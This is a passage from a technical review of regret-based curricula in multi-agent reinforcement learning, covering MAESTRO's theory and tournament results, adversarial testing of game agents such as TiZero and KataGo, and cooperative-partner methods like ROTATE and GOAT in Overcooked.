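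The condition is less demanding than it looks, even though opponents usually differ in skill. Halpern and Pass prove that a policy's largest regret over all opponents, including those that randomise, is always reached against one that doesn't. So it is enough for the best possible return to be the same against every opponent that doesn't randomise, provided the teacher can choose any of them. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition because every fixed move loses to some other move. Playing each move a third of the time is the only policy that minimises the largest regret, and it is also the only Nash equilibrium.

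LaserTag may come close to meeting this condition if every frozen copy has habits that a specialist could learn to exploit. The best possible return would then be near 1 against every copy on any maze that connects the agents. The condition would fail on a maze where the starting positions let a skilled copy defend against any attack but leave a weak copy exposed. The teacher might prefer the weak copy on that maze.

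Another way to repair the result is to change the teacher instead of restricting the game. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) considers players who don't know one another's private information and have no probabilities for it. In its *minimax-regret equilibrium*, each player minimises its largest regret over what the others' private information might be, taking their strategies as given. MAESTRO's teacher would then choose levels by regret and, on each level, the opponent that minimises the student's return. With only one level, this gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, so the student in the safe/attack game would always play safe. The teacher would need separate criteria for levels and opponents, though it could still choose them as pairs.

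### From the theorem to the algorithm

Even the minimax-regret guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, which MAESTRO may never reach. In the safe/attack game, for example, suppose the teacher always picks the opponent with the higher regret. It then sends only guarded opponents while the student attacks more than 10/11 of the time, and only careless ones while the student attacks less often. A student that learns quickly can overshoot 10/11 each time the teacher switches.

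MAESTRO's rule for drawing opponents also departs from the theorem. It gives every copy a probability of at least λ/*N*, which is equivalent to picking the top copy with probability 1 − λ and a uniformly random one otherwise. Under Jiang and colleagues' bound for a mixture of regret-seeking and random teachers, with λ = 0.1, the student's largest regret could exceed the minimum by up to 0.2 times the range of returns, or 0.4 in LaserTag, even if the teacher chose levels perfectly. They also construct a one-step game in which the random share leaves the student with extra regret. MAESTRO draws levels by rank and staleness, which moves it further from strictly maximizing regret.

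In LaserTag, the error in estimated regret happens to provide the condition that the theorem needs in the faulty half of its proof. The first term of the MaxMC estimate is 1 for every pair on which the student has ever won, so among those pairs the teacher picks the opponent against which the student expects to do worst. But the error also moves the teacher away from true regret, which weakens the student's minimax-regret guarantee.

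The co-players depart further from the theorem's assumptions than the regret estimates do. Samvelyan and colleagues justify the modified game by treating each co-player as effectively omniscient, on the grounds that it has evolved to do as well as possible against the student on the levels in its buffer. In the algorithm, a co-player is a frozen copy of the student. It gets no extra information about the maze, and it stops learning before its buffer contains any levels. The teacher can partly make up for this by matching copies to mazes, but in LaserTag it has only about five copies to choose from.

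With a finite population, the minimax regret guarantee covers only the opponents in that population. If every copy in the safe/attack game were careless, a student that always attacked would have zero regret and nothing left to learn, but it would lose every game against a guarded opponent. Later copies might be guarded if the student had a reason to learn to guard, but the guarantee for the current population doesn't ensure this.

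The corollary similarly covers only levels that the teacher still uses at equilibrium, although Samvelyan and colleagues write in their introduction that a student with full observability reaches a Nash policy in every environment. On any other level, the student's regret can be as high as the minimax value. Suppose the safe/attack game had a second level, which the student could recognise, where pressing a button earned 0.9 and doing anything else earned nothing, whatever the opponent did. A student that never pressed the button would have a regret of 0.9 there, slightly less than the 10/11 on the first level, so the teacher would never send the second level and the student would never learn to press the button. This is the regret stagnation that Beukman and colleagues describe for single agents.

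Finally, the theorem assumes a zero-sum game, and MultiCarRacing, unlike LaserTag, isn't one. The second car to reach a tile earns points without taking any from the first. Both cars also lose 0.1 points at every step, and during training they are penalised for driving on grass or backwards. Their combined score therefore depends on how well both drive, and an opponent that maximises its own points doesn't necessarily minimise the student's.

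The best possible return also varies between racing opponents. Against a very slow car, a good driver could reach nearly every tile first and earn close to 1,000 points before penalties, but a very fast car might hold any driver to about half of that. So if the student is still losing many points through poor driving, a teacher with exact regret scores could select a slow opponent that the student already beats. The theorem doesn't apply to such a race, but the minimax-regret guarantee could, because it depends only on the student's returns, not the opponent's.

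## Tests against unseen opponents on unseen levels

No one has proved that MAESTRO's training reaches an equilibrium, so the evidence for the method is largely how well its students play. Samvelyan and colleagues entered them in a tournament against agents trained with the six baseline methods, on levels none of them had seen. MAESTRO's students did best in both games. However, none of their opponents had trained specifically to beat them, and when researchers later searched for mistakes made by a strong football agent, they found weaknesses that ordinary matches had not revealed.

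### The tournament

Each baseline combines random levels or robust Prioritized Level Replay with self-play, fictitious self-play or prioritised fictitious self-play. All seven methods train the student with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

The LaserTag tests keep the same rules as training but use mazes designed by people instead of mazes with randomly placed walls. In MultiCarRacing, the test tracks copy Formula One circuits. Each car receives a 96 × 96 pixel overhead image of its surroundings and controls its steering, accelerator and brakes. A race ends when the two cars have between them reached every tile, or when one leaves the map. The car with the higher return wins.

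| | LaserTag | MultiCarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| Test levels | 13 | 21 |
| Trained agents per method | 10 | 5 |
| Pairings of agents for each two methods | 100 | 25 |
| Episodes per pairing on each level | 5 | 5 |
| Episodes for each two methods | 6,500 | 2,625 |

The paper gives the number of tracks as 20 in one place, but only 21 fits the episode count.

A method's *round-robin return* is its average return against all the other methods. Over 6,500 episodes, luck within individual games adds a standard error of only about 0.012, assuming wins and losses are equally likely and there are no draws. But these episodes involve only 20 trained agents, ten from each method, and each racing comparison involves only ten agents. Some training runs turn out better than others, so the error bars in the paper show the variation between runs.

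### MAESTRO against the baselines

In LaserTag, MAESTRO finished with a higher round-robin return than any baseline. The paper shows this in a chart without printed values, but the axis labels in the conference version run from −0.1 to 0.1, so the lead was probably modest. If there were no draws, an average return of 0.1 would mean winning 55% of games.

Methods based on self-play were ahead early in training. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this to more frequent policy updates, but their chart compares the methods after equal numbers of updates, so update frequency can't fully explain the lead. Part of the reason may be that in self-play the opponent improves along with the student, while MAESTRO's students probably faced only an untrained opponent for the first 8,000 of their 40,000 updates.

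In racing, MAESTRO beat all six baselines, again according to charts, and its cars spent less time on the grass. The baselines with level replay did better than those with random tracks, so choosing tracks helped even without choosing opponents to match them.

The time on the grass suggests that part of MAESTRO's advantage was better driving, since a car that stays on the track collects tiles sooner whoever the opponent is. But an opponent can also push a car onto the grass, and videos released with the paper show MAESTRO's cars blocking their opponents and forcing them off the road. Having every car drive the test tracks alone would help separate driving skill from skill at obstructing opponents.

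Counting only updates also leaves out the extra steps that MAESTRO and the level replay baselines use to score new levels. Samvelyan puts the full runs at about 1 billion steps in LaserTag and 40 million in racing, at least twice as many as the students learn from. Baselines with random levels learn from every episode, so they could make about twice as many updates with the same total number of steps. The comparison with the level replay baselines is fairer because they use the same replay rate as MAESTRO.

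A more basic mismatch is that MAESTRO is designed to minimise the largest regret, while the tournament ranks methods by average return. Suppose one method has a return of 0.1 on all 13 mazes, and another has 0.25 on 12 of them and −0.9 on the other. The second method has the higher average, 0.16, although it nearly always loses on one maze. The paper charts the results for each level, which would reveal a maze like that, but it doesn't report a worst-case score.

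The choice of summary statistic can change which agent looks best. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested single agents under attack and found that both the mean and the median ranked an agent with catastrophic failures first, above one that avoided them. The paper recommends *conditional value at risk*, which averages only the worst results, up to a chosen share of the total.

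### Specialists on their own level

Samvelyan and colleagues also compared MAESTRO with specialists on four LaserTag levels and three Formula One tracks. Each specialist trained only on the level where it was tested, for as many updates as the MAESTRO students, which had never seen that level. The MAESTRO students won on average in both games. Their margin in racing was probably not large, since the labels on the win-rate chart stop at 0.6.

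The specialist has had far more practice on the level, but only against the opponents that its own training produced. If both agents in a self-play run learn to take the left-hand corridor, the specialist gets little practice against an opponent coming from the right. Samvelyan and colleagues likewise credit MAESTRO's curriculum with producing policies that cope better with unfamiliar opponents.

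The comparison doesn't establish that regret was responsible. Students trained by self-play on random levels might also have beaten the specialists, which would suggest that the variety of levels was the cause, but the paper doesn't report that match. The comparison also doesn't show that the MAESTRO students played close to optimally on these levels, because the specialists had practised on the right level but apparently not against the agent they would meet there.

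### Separate buffers or the choice of opponent

MAESTRO differs from the baselines in how it chooses opponents and in keeping a separate level buffer for each one. In the ablation, which changed only how opponents are chosen, the regret rule did better than uniform choice or win-rate weighting.

The win-rate variant is similar to the baseline that combines level replay with prioritised fictitious self-play, but it has a separate buffer for each opponent, while the baseline has one for all of them. The paper reports the variant in an ablation and not in the tournament, so it's unclear how much the separate buffers and the regret rule each contributed to MAESTRO's overall lead. If the variant had entered the tournament, its lead over that baseline would have indicated what the buffers contribute, and MAESTRO's lead over the variant would have indicated what the regret rule contributes.

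This matters for the argument that levels and opponents need to be chosen together. Separate buffers already score levels and opponents as pairs, so if they produced most of the gain, a simpler rule for choosing opponents might work nearly as well.

### How unfamiliar the opponents were

No student had trained against the tournament opponents, but these opponents were trained with the same level generator, learning algorithm and reward function as the students. Four of the six baselines also used frozen past copies as opponents during training. The tournament opponents may therefore have behaved much like the students. People, hand-written bots or agents trained in a very different way would have been a harder test of how well the students adapt.

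Samvelyan and colleagues may also have used some of the test levels to choose their settings. They chose the settings by performance on validation levels, but they describe only one set of hand-made levels for each game. If the validation levels came from that set, the results could be slightly too favourable, though this would apply to the baselines as well.

A stricter test is to freeze the finished student and train a new opponent to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a standard measure and applies it to Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Because Solly no longer changes, the new opponent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which a small network can learn to solve. Opponents trained this way earned an average reward of about 1 per round against a version of Solly from very early in its training.

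In fighting games, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used PPO to train such exploiters. An agent trained only in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all the agents trained with two-player methods, such as league training and Policy-Space Response Oracles. Human players also tried to exploit the agents. The paper concludes from both experiments that existing methods still struggle to learn strategies that can't be exploited in Street Fighter. Training against a population may therefore have made MAESTRO's students harder to exploit too, but it probably did not remove every weakness.

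An exploiter that fails to find a weakness provides weaker evidence about an agent's robustness than one that succeeds. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* found that attack settings that worked against one agent often failed against others, so it tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. Doing anything similar for LaserTag would take a lot of compute, but even a few exploiters would reveal more about the students' weaknesses than more games between the existing agents.

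Training an exploiter also minimizes the student's return rather than maximizing its regret. To test MAESTRO on regret, its own standard, researchers would need to train an exploiter and then train another agent to beat that exploiter on the same level. The difference between that agent's return and the student's would estimate the student's regret.

An attack on the Go program KataGo came close to this kind of test. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although amateur players could beat them easily. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, KataGo's average return was below −0.94, while a policy that reliably beat the attackers would earn nearly 1. KataGo's regret against them was therefore close to the maximum of 2, even though it plays very well against normal opponents.

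In racing, an exploiter would also need an objective that doesn't reward sabotage. The game isn't zero-sum, so a car rewarded only for lowering the student's score might give up its own race to get in the way. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this kind of sabotage in a coin-collecting game, where an adversary trained to minimise the other agent's reward collected no coins, so every agent it faced earned nothing. The paper's alternative attacks, one of them based on regret, found real weaknesses without sabotage. For example, one agent relied on others moving around it clockwise.

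Public matches also provide opponents from outside the training system. The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spent two months on the public one-on-one ladder of the strategy game Generals.io. It held first place and beat the strongest human players and earlier bots. It trained by self-play without a population, so a population isn't always necessary to do well against outside opponents, given enough computing power.

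### Searching for the mistakes of a finished agent

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, a method that tests trained agents by searching for levels rather than by training opponents. The paper applies it to TiZero, which plays 11-a-side games in the Google Research Football simulator. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin.

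A level in these experiments is a set of starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players. To estimate TiZero's regret, MADRID lets another policy take over one of the teams and checks whether it does better than TiZero would. There are 51 of these *reference policies*, consisting of 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three bots that come with the simulator. If π<sub>T</sub> is TiZero and π<sub>R</sub> is a reference policy, the estimate is

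$$\widetilde{\text{Regret}}(\theta) = V^{\theta}(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

A team gets 1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, and either event ends the episode. If neither happens within 128 steps, both teams get 0. A full match lasts 3,000 steps.

The best response does at least as well as any reference policy, so with enough games this difference is a lower bound on true regret. Because MADRID calculates the difference from game results, without a value function, it avoids the errors in value predictions that affect MaxMC and positive value loss.

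The search divides the pitch into 160 areas according to the position of the ball. It stores one level for each combination of area and reference policy, up to 8,160 in all. It begins with random levels, then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored level and its reference policy.
2. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Estimate TiZero's regret from four repeats.
4. Store the new level if its area has no level for that reference policy, or one with lower estimated regret.

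This is a *quality-diversity* search, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. Here, a good solution is a situation that TiZero handles badly, and the grid makes the search cover the whole pitch.

On random levels, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on average. On about 90% of the levels MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining episodes ended without a goal. MADRID found high-regret levels all over the pitch, though the highest estimates tended to be near the goal the reference policy was attacking.

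Many of TiZero's mistakes were basic. It passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, and three defenders failed to stop an attacker who walked past them. According to Samvelyan's thesis, TiZero also sometimes hesitated in front of goal until the goalkeeper took the ball, while one of the simulator's built-in bots shot at once and scored.

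Some of the high estimates are probably due to luck. Suppose TiZero and a reference policy are equally good on a given level, each scoring in a quarter of the episodes and conceding in another quarter. With four repeats, the regret estimate would still be at least 1 about 3.8% of the time. The search never rescores a stored level, so a lucky estimate stays until a higher one replaces it. If the 90% figure comes from the same episodes, it is probably somewhat too high.

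Luck can't explain all of the high scores, though. Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a version that filled the same grid with new random levels instead of changing stored ones. It kept up with MADRID at first but then fell behind. If the high scores had been pure chance, making small changes to high-scoring levels would have worked no better than generating new ones at random.

It is less clear how often these mistakes would matter in a real match, since the search can place players in positions that rarely occur in normal play. MADRID also uses TiZero as the opposing team in both terms of the regret estimate, so it varies the level and the policy used for comparison, but not the co-player.

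A quality-diversity search can vary the opponents as well. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) evolves both sides of a contest, alternating between them each generation. A similar search could test MAESTRO's trained students by looking for mazes and opponents together. The MADRID experiments tested only TiZero, so they do not show whether training on high-regret pairs leaves an agent with fewer such weaknesses.

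### Later work

Nobody seems to have independently replicated MAESTRO's competitive results, and later work has mostly taken the idea in other directions. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes both the levels and the policies. It proposes several changes to the current level, and the algorithm keeps the one on which a Nash equilibrium mixture of the stored policies earns the least. The adversary is the level designer, so *COvolve* doesn't test the joint choice of level and opponent. It also selects levels by low return instead of high regret. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) is closer to MAESTRO because it chooses levels and co-players in pairs, but it trains agents to cooperate with people, so the co-player is a partner.

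## What regret measures when the co-player is a partner

Regret is calculated the same way in cooperative games as in zero-sum games like LaserTag. But partners in a cooperative game receive the same reward, so a partner that keeps the student's return low is failing at its own task, whereas a LaserTag opponent that does so is playing well. A teacher that trains partners to cause regret can therefore end up with partners that cooperate badly, and cooperative methods differ mainly in how they prevent this.

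### Shared rewards and conventions

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which an agent assumes that the other player makes no mistakes. In the zero-sum game, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In the shared-reward game, it expects 8 points but gets 1, the worst result in the game, when its partner makes a mistake.

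Two players can also fail without either making a mistake, because many tasks have several equally good solutions and the players may choose different ones. A *convention* is one of several workable ways for partners to divide or order a task. For example, agents trained together on the cooperative card game Hanabi learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell their partner that its newest card was playable, which no human partner would understand straight away. Self-play encourages such conventions because the student only has to agree with its own copy. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that the student keeps following the convention it learned even when a new partner does something else.

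*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating well with a new partner without practicing together first. *Ad hoc teamwork* is nearly the same problem, but it also assumes that the unknown partners are competent. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this research, gives the example of warehouse robots from different manufacturers.

The standard test is Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. There are five original kitchens, each of them a level in the sense used so far:

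- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other.
- In Coordination Ring, they have to travel around a loop without blocking each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate half with everything needed to make soup, but one is closer to the onions and the other to the delivery point.
- In Forced Coordination, one cook has the onions and plates and the other has the pots, so neither can deliver anything alone.
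- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a central counter saves carrying them around it.

Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but struggled to match an agent trained only to imitate people when the partner was a model of human players. The human model's limited skill was only part of the reason, since an agent trained with that same model did far better than the self-play agents.

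### Three partners

Suppose a teacher can choose between three partners in one kitchen:

| Partner | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Unfamiliar convention | 100 | 20 | **80** |
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 10 |

A teacher that selects for the lowest return picks the useless partner, with whom every policy scores 0 and the student can learn nothing. Selecting for the highest regret instead leads it to the partner with the unfamiliar convention, because another policy would score 80 points more than the student's with that partner.

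In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) call this gap *cooperative regret*. As with opponents, minimising average regret over a fixed mixture of partners is the same as maximising average return, so the two goals differ only when a teacher chooses the student's partners.

Regret is the obvious choice if the teacher can only choose among the three partners in the table. Wang and colleagues instead train new partners to maximize regret, which lets them find other ways to raise the score.

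### How a partner can inflate regret

Regret alone doesn't ensure that a partner is any good. Wang and colleagues show this with a game in which each player makes one move and both receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Student plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Student plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the partner plays X, the team gets 5 whatever the student does, so regret is 0. If the partner plays Y, a student that plays A with probability *p* has regret 1 − *p*. A partner trained to cause regret therefore plays Y, even though the team then gets less whatever the student does.

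To rule out such partners, Wang and colleagues require *competent partners*, with whom some policy can reach at least a set return *K*. They enforce this by adding a bonus to the partner's objective, which is the return it achieves with its best response, multiplied by a weight λ:

$$\max_{\pi'} \; \big[V(\pi^{*},\pi') - V(\pi,\pi')\big] + \lambda\, V(\pi^{*},\pi')$$

In the small game, any λ above 0.25 makes X the better choice for the partner, whatever the student does.

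The weight also sets a guaranteed minimum. Suppose that returns range from 0 to 100 and that the most capable partner would reach 100 with its best response. That partner's objective is at least 100λ, because regret can't be negative. Now let *b* be the return that the partner with the highest objective reaches with its own best response. Its regret is at most *b*, so its objective is at most *b* + λ*b*. This must be at least 100λ, and therefore

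$$b \ge \frac{100\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

For a floor of 60, λ has to be at least 1.5. In general, for a floor of *K*, λ has to be at least (*K* − *R*<sub>min</sub>)/(*R*<sub>max</sub> − *K*), where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest return any partner can reach with its best response and *R*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest return any partner can cause the student to get.

The bonus doesn't stop a partner from cooperating with its own best response and spoiling the game for everyone else. Adding such a partner to the earlier table gives:

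| Partner | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret | Regret + 1.5 × best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar convention | 100 | 20 | 80 | 230 |
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 10 | 160 |
| Spoiler | 100 | 0 | **100** | **250** |

The spoiler meets the floor of 60, since its best response reaches 100. A larger weight wouldn't help, because it would raise the spoiler's objective and the unfamiliar partner's by the same amount.

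Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cook in a narrow corridor that works well until someone gets too close, then stops for the rest of the episode. The best response to this robot keeps its distance and never triggers the stop. Once a student has triggered it, the kitchen is blocked and no partner could deliver a soup. Other spoilers use a *handshake*, an arbitrary sequence of opening moves that only the best response knows, and stop cooperating if the other player doesn't complete it.

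This problem doesn't normally arise when a teacher chooses levels. A level generator sets the starting layout, and fixed rules determine what happens next. A maze has the same walls whichever student enters it, but a partner can change its behaviour in response to the student's.

### Regret from every state

ROTATE, Wang and colleagues' method, measures regret from states throughout the game, as well as from the start. Some of these are states that the partner reaches with the student, and others are states that it reaches with its best response. From each one, the method compares the return the best response could still achieve with the return the student would achieve. The partner's objective is the sum of four averages:

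$$\text{Regret}_{\text{student}} + \text{Regret}_{\text{best}} + \lambda_1 V_{\text{student}} + \lambda_2 V_{\text{best}}$$

The subscripts show who was playing with the partner when the game reached the state. *V* is the return that the partner and its best response could achieve from that state.

To see what this does to the spoiler, suppose all the states come early enough that nearly the whole return is still to play for. Once the student has triggered the spoiler, no policy can earn anything, so both terms for states reached with the student are 0. In a state reached with the best response, the game is still going well, but the student soon triggers the spoiler if it takes over. With both weights at 1.5, the totals are:

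| Partner | Regret, student's states | Regret, best response's states | Weighted returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar convention | 80 | 80 | 150 + 150 | **460** |
| Spoiler | 0 | 100 | 0 + 150 | 250 |

Here the unfamiliar partner would outscore the spoiler even without the weighted returns, by 160 to 100. But if the student already earned 60 with the unfamiliar convention, the spoiler would score higher on the regret terms alone, by 100 to 80. With the weighted returns included, the unfamiliar partner would still outscore the spoiler, by 380 to 250.

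Handshakes also become less useful. If the best response completes the handshake and the student then takes over, the partner will cooperate with the student, so regret is low. If the student fails the handshake and the best response then takes over, the partner won't cooperate with the best response either, which lowers the weighted return.

Wang and colleagues prove a floor for this objective too. In the running example, it is again 60 when both weights are 1.5, assuming the best and worst returns from the visited states are still 100 and 0. But this floor applies to an average that gives half its weight to states reached with the student, so a partner could meet it by scoring 100 from the best response's states and only 20 from the student's. The objective therefore limits spoiling but does not rule it out. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not proved that competence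 in these states helps the student learn.

ROTATE alternates between training partners and training the student. Each round, it freezes the student and trains one new partner and that partner's best response from scratch. It adds the partner to a population, then trains the student with partners drawn uniformly from that population. Favouring the hardest partners could keep selecting those with irreducible regret. The student's memory of the episode so far can help it work out what kind of partner it has. Training ends after 20 or 30 rounds, depending on the task.

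To collect data for the objective, the algorithm has the partner play with the student, then restarts from some of the states they reached, with the best response replacing the student. It also does the reverse, starting with the best response and then replacing it with the student. This requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state or swap players in the middle of an episode. It is harder if the players need memory, because the new player hasn't seen what happened before the swap.

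### The sabotage game

Wang and colleagues tested the objective in a game of up to five rounds. In each round, both players choose between two cooperative moves and a sabotage move, which loses the team 1 point and ends the game immediately. Players see all earlier moves, so there are 341 situations in which a partner might choose sabotage.

In over a third of these situations, partners trained on regret measured only from the start chose sabotage almost every time, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it in any of them. The competence bonus helped less on its own. With λ at 5 and regret still measured only from the start, the average probability of sabotage was 0.21. With ROTATE's objective, a weight of 3 on the student's states reduced it to zero, even with no weight on the best response's states. A weight of 5 on the best response's states and none on the student's left it at 0.08.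 This is consistent with the reason for the method, since the student's states are where a partner's sabotage does harm.

### Results with unfamiliar partners

The main tests used the five Overcooked kitchens and Level-Based Foraging, a game on a 7 × 7 grid in which two agents have to work together to pick up each piece of food. For each task, Wang and colleagues prepared 9 to 13 test partners. Some came from self-play, some from a method that trains partners to be incompatible with one another, and some were hand-written. The table gives average returns with these partners, as the percentage of food collected in foraging and as points in Overcooked:

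| Task | ROTATE | Minimax Return | PAIRED | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | **89.5** | 19.0 | 63.8 | 85.8 |
| Cramped Room | **175.1** | 107.9 | 85.8 | 145.2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | **258.6** | 186.2 | 168.3 |
| Counter Circuit | **83.2** | 64.6 | 75.3 | 71.7 |
| Coordination Ring | **115.5** | 77.9 | 101.6 | 111.6 |
| Forced Coordination | **107.0** | 36.3 | 50.5 | 103.5 |

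Minimax Return trains partners to minimise the student's return. PAIRED, adapted from Dennis and colleagues' level-design algorithm, trains the partner to maximise regret from the start of the game, with no competence bonus and no population. CoMeDi, from 2023, trains partners one at a time to work badly with earlier ones, but also rewards them for cooperating in situations that mix the two styles of play. Wang and colleagues tested three other baselines, none of which came first or second on any task.

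ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi was small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, where comparing individual runs didn't clearly favour either method. Its worst-case advantage was more consistent. On the same five tasks, ROTATE also had the highest return with its most difficult test partner, measured as a share of the best possible return with that partner.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the kitchen where it lost, a cook can manage alone. The best teams there still divide the work, but a hostile partner can't reduce the return to zero, so the student learns to make soup by itself, which is enough to do well with most partners. Minimax Return came last in foraging and Forced Coordination, where nobody can score alone. Choosing partners by the lowest return is therefore reasonable only when the student doesn't really need the partner.

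Higher competence weights made the training partners more cooperative, and the student's returns with them rose, but its returns with the test partners didn't always rise. High weights worked best in foraging, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, while intermediate weights worked best in the other three kitchens. A very accommodating partner gives the student little reason to learn another convention. Wang and colleagues had to tune the weights separately for each task, and someone with a new task would have to do the same.

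The evidence for measuring regret from every state is weaker in these tasks than in the sabotage game. When Wang and colleagues measured regret only from the start and left out the competence bonus, returns fell on every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Adding the bonus back closed part of the gap on four of the six tasks. They conclude that the simpler bonus is enough to reduce sabotage in these benchmarks, though they expect the full objective to matter more elsewhere.

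They also checked the finished partners for handshakes by mixing random moves into the best response's play. A partner that relies on a secret signal should suddenly stop cooperating at some level of noise, but in Counter Circuit the average return fell gradually, from 141 with no noise to 136 with 20% random moves and 102 with 50%. The partners had also learned recognisably different conventions, such as passing onions over the counter or carrying them around the left side. In foraging, however, 2 of the 30 partners did nothing. The competence floor applies to a partner that fully maximises the objective, and training doesn't always produce one.

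These results concern only the choice of partner. Each student was tested in the same kitchen where it trained, and only the cooks' starting positions changed. In foraging, the food and players start in random places, but no teacher chooses those places. A student that copes with many partners in Counter Circuit may still fail in a kitchen it has never seen.

### A second benchmark and the problem of the best response

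*JaxAHT* includes a larger comparison on two sizes of foraging grid, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi. It tried up to 140 settings for each method on each task and chose among them using a separate set of partners. ROTATE, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. *JaxAHT*'s corresponding author, Caroline Wang, is also the first author of *ROTATE*, so the comparison is not an independent check of that method.

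Fictitious Co-Play's strong performance is the most interesting result. The method doesn't use regret. It runs self-play many times with different random seeds, saves copies at several stages of training, and trains the student with all of them. In Wang and colleagues' earlier tests it was well behind ROTATE, scoring 129 points to 175 in Cramped Room. But they had not enlarged its population to use the full training budget that the other methods received, whereas *JaxAHT* did. Some of ROTATE's original lead may have come from how the comparison was set up.

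The benchmark results also show a problem with estimating regret. To estimate the best possible return with a partner, researchers usually train a new agent with that partner alone. In several cases, students that had trained with many partners earned higher returns with a given partner than the agent trained only with that partner. If the estimate of the best return is too low, so is the estimated regret. The error is likely to be largest for partners that are hard to learn with from scratch, which include some of those the teacher most needs to find.

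ROTATE depends on such estimates during training. Wang and colleagues checked five partners in Counter Circuit by training new best responses for twice as long. The average difference was 0.9 points, but individual results ranged from 29 points lower to 23 points higher. The student's estimated regret in Counter Circuit peaked at 25 to 50 points in each round, so errors of this size could change which partner looks hardest. In Asymmetric Advantages, estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round. True regret can't be negative, so the new best responses did worse than the student they were supposed to outperform.

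### Searching a model of cooperative partners

Another way to prevent sabotage is to restrict the partners the teacher can produce. GOAT does this with a model of cooperative play that stays frozen while the student trains (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025, *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*).

The model comes from Liang and colleagues' earlier method, GAMMA. It learns from recorded games to summarise a player's style as a short list of numbers, and to predict the player's moves from that list and the game so far. A new list then gives a new partner, often with a style between those in the recordings. GAMMA draws the lists at random, whereas GOAT trains a small network, the adversary, to pick lists that give partners with high regret. The adversary can't alter the model, only find partners it already contains, so it can't train a partner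 to spoil the game.

GOAT also avoids training a best response. It estimates regret as the return the partner gets with a copy of itself minus the return it gets with the student. This takes much less compute, and the estimate can't overstate true regret on average, because the best response does at least as well as the copy. But the estimate works badly for specialists. One of Wang and colleagues' hand-written test partners only puts onions in pots. In Counter Circuit, a good teammate can reach about 95 points with this partner, but two copies of the partner would never deliver a soup. If the student scored 40 with it, true regret would be about 55 and GOAT's estimate would be −40. The adversary would therefore avoid a partner that could teach the student a lot.

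Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people recruited online, who each played one round with each of six agents. The study used Counter Circuit and a harder kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, where the cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes. In the harder kitchen, GOAT's score with people was 38% higher than GAMMA's. In Counter Circuit, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly, and Chaudhary and colleagues think this is because both were close to the best possible score.

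Since GAMMA draws partners at random from the same kind of model, this comparison comes closer than most to isolating the effect of choosing partners by regret. It suggests that choosing this way helps when the task can be done in several quite different ways. The statistics deserve some caution, though, because one reported p-value is about 10<sup>−180</sup>, which is hard to explain with 40 participants unless the test treated many measurements from the same games as independent.

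Chaudhary and colleagues also trained a version whose adversary looked for the lowest return. It kept returning to one small region of the model, which included a partner that stood still in a corner. When paired with a model of human play, its students did worse than GOAT's. So freezing the model prevents learned sabotage, but the teacher still needs regret to avoid useless partners. The adversary will also never find a convention that people use if the recordings leave it out and the model can't build it from others.

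### Choosing among fixed partners

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, restrict the teacher further, so that it chooses only how often the student meets each partner in a finite set of already trained partners. They train these partners in separate groups of different sizes, with different attitudes to risk and to the rewards of others, so that each group is likely to develop its own habits. Some of the student's training games also include several copies of the student, or only copies.

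If β is the mixture of training games and *U*(π, β) is the student's average return under it, one version of their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\beta}\; U(\pi,\beta)$$

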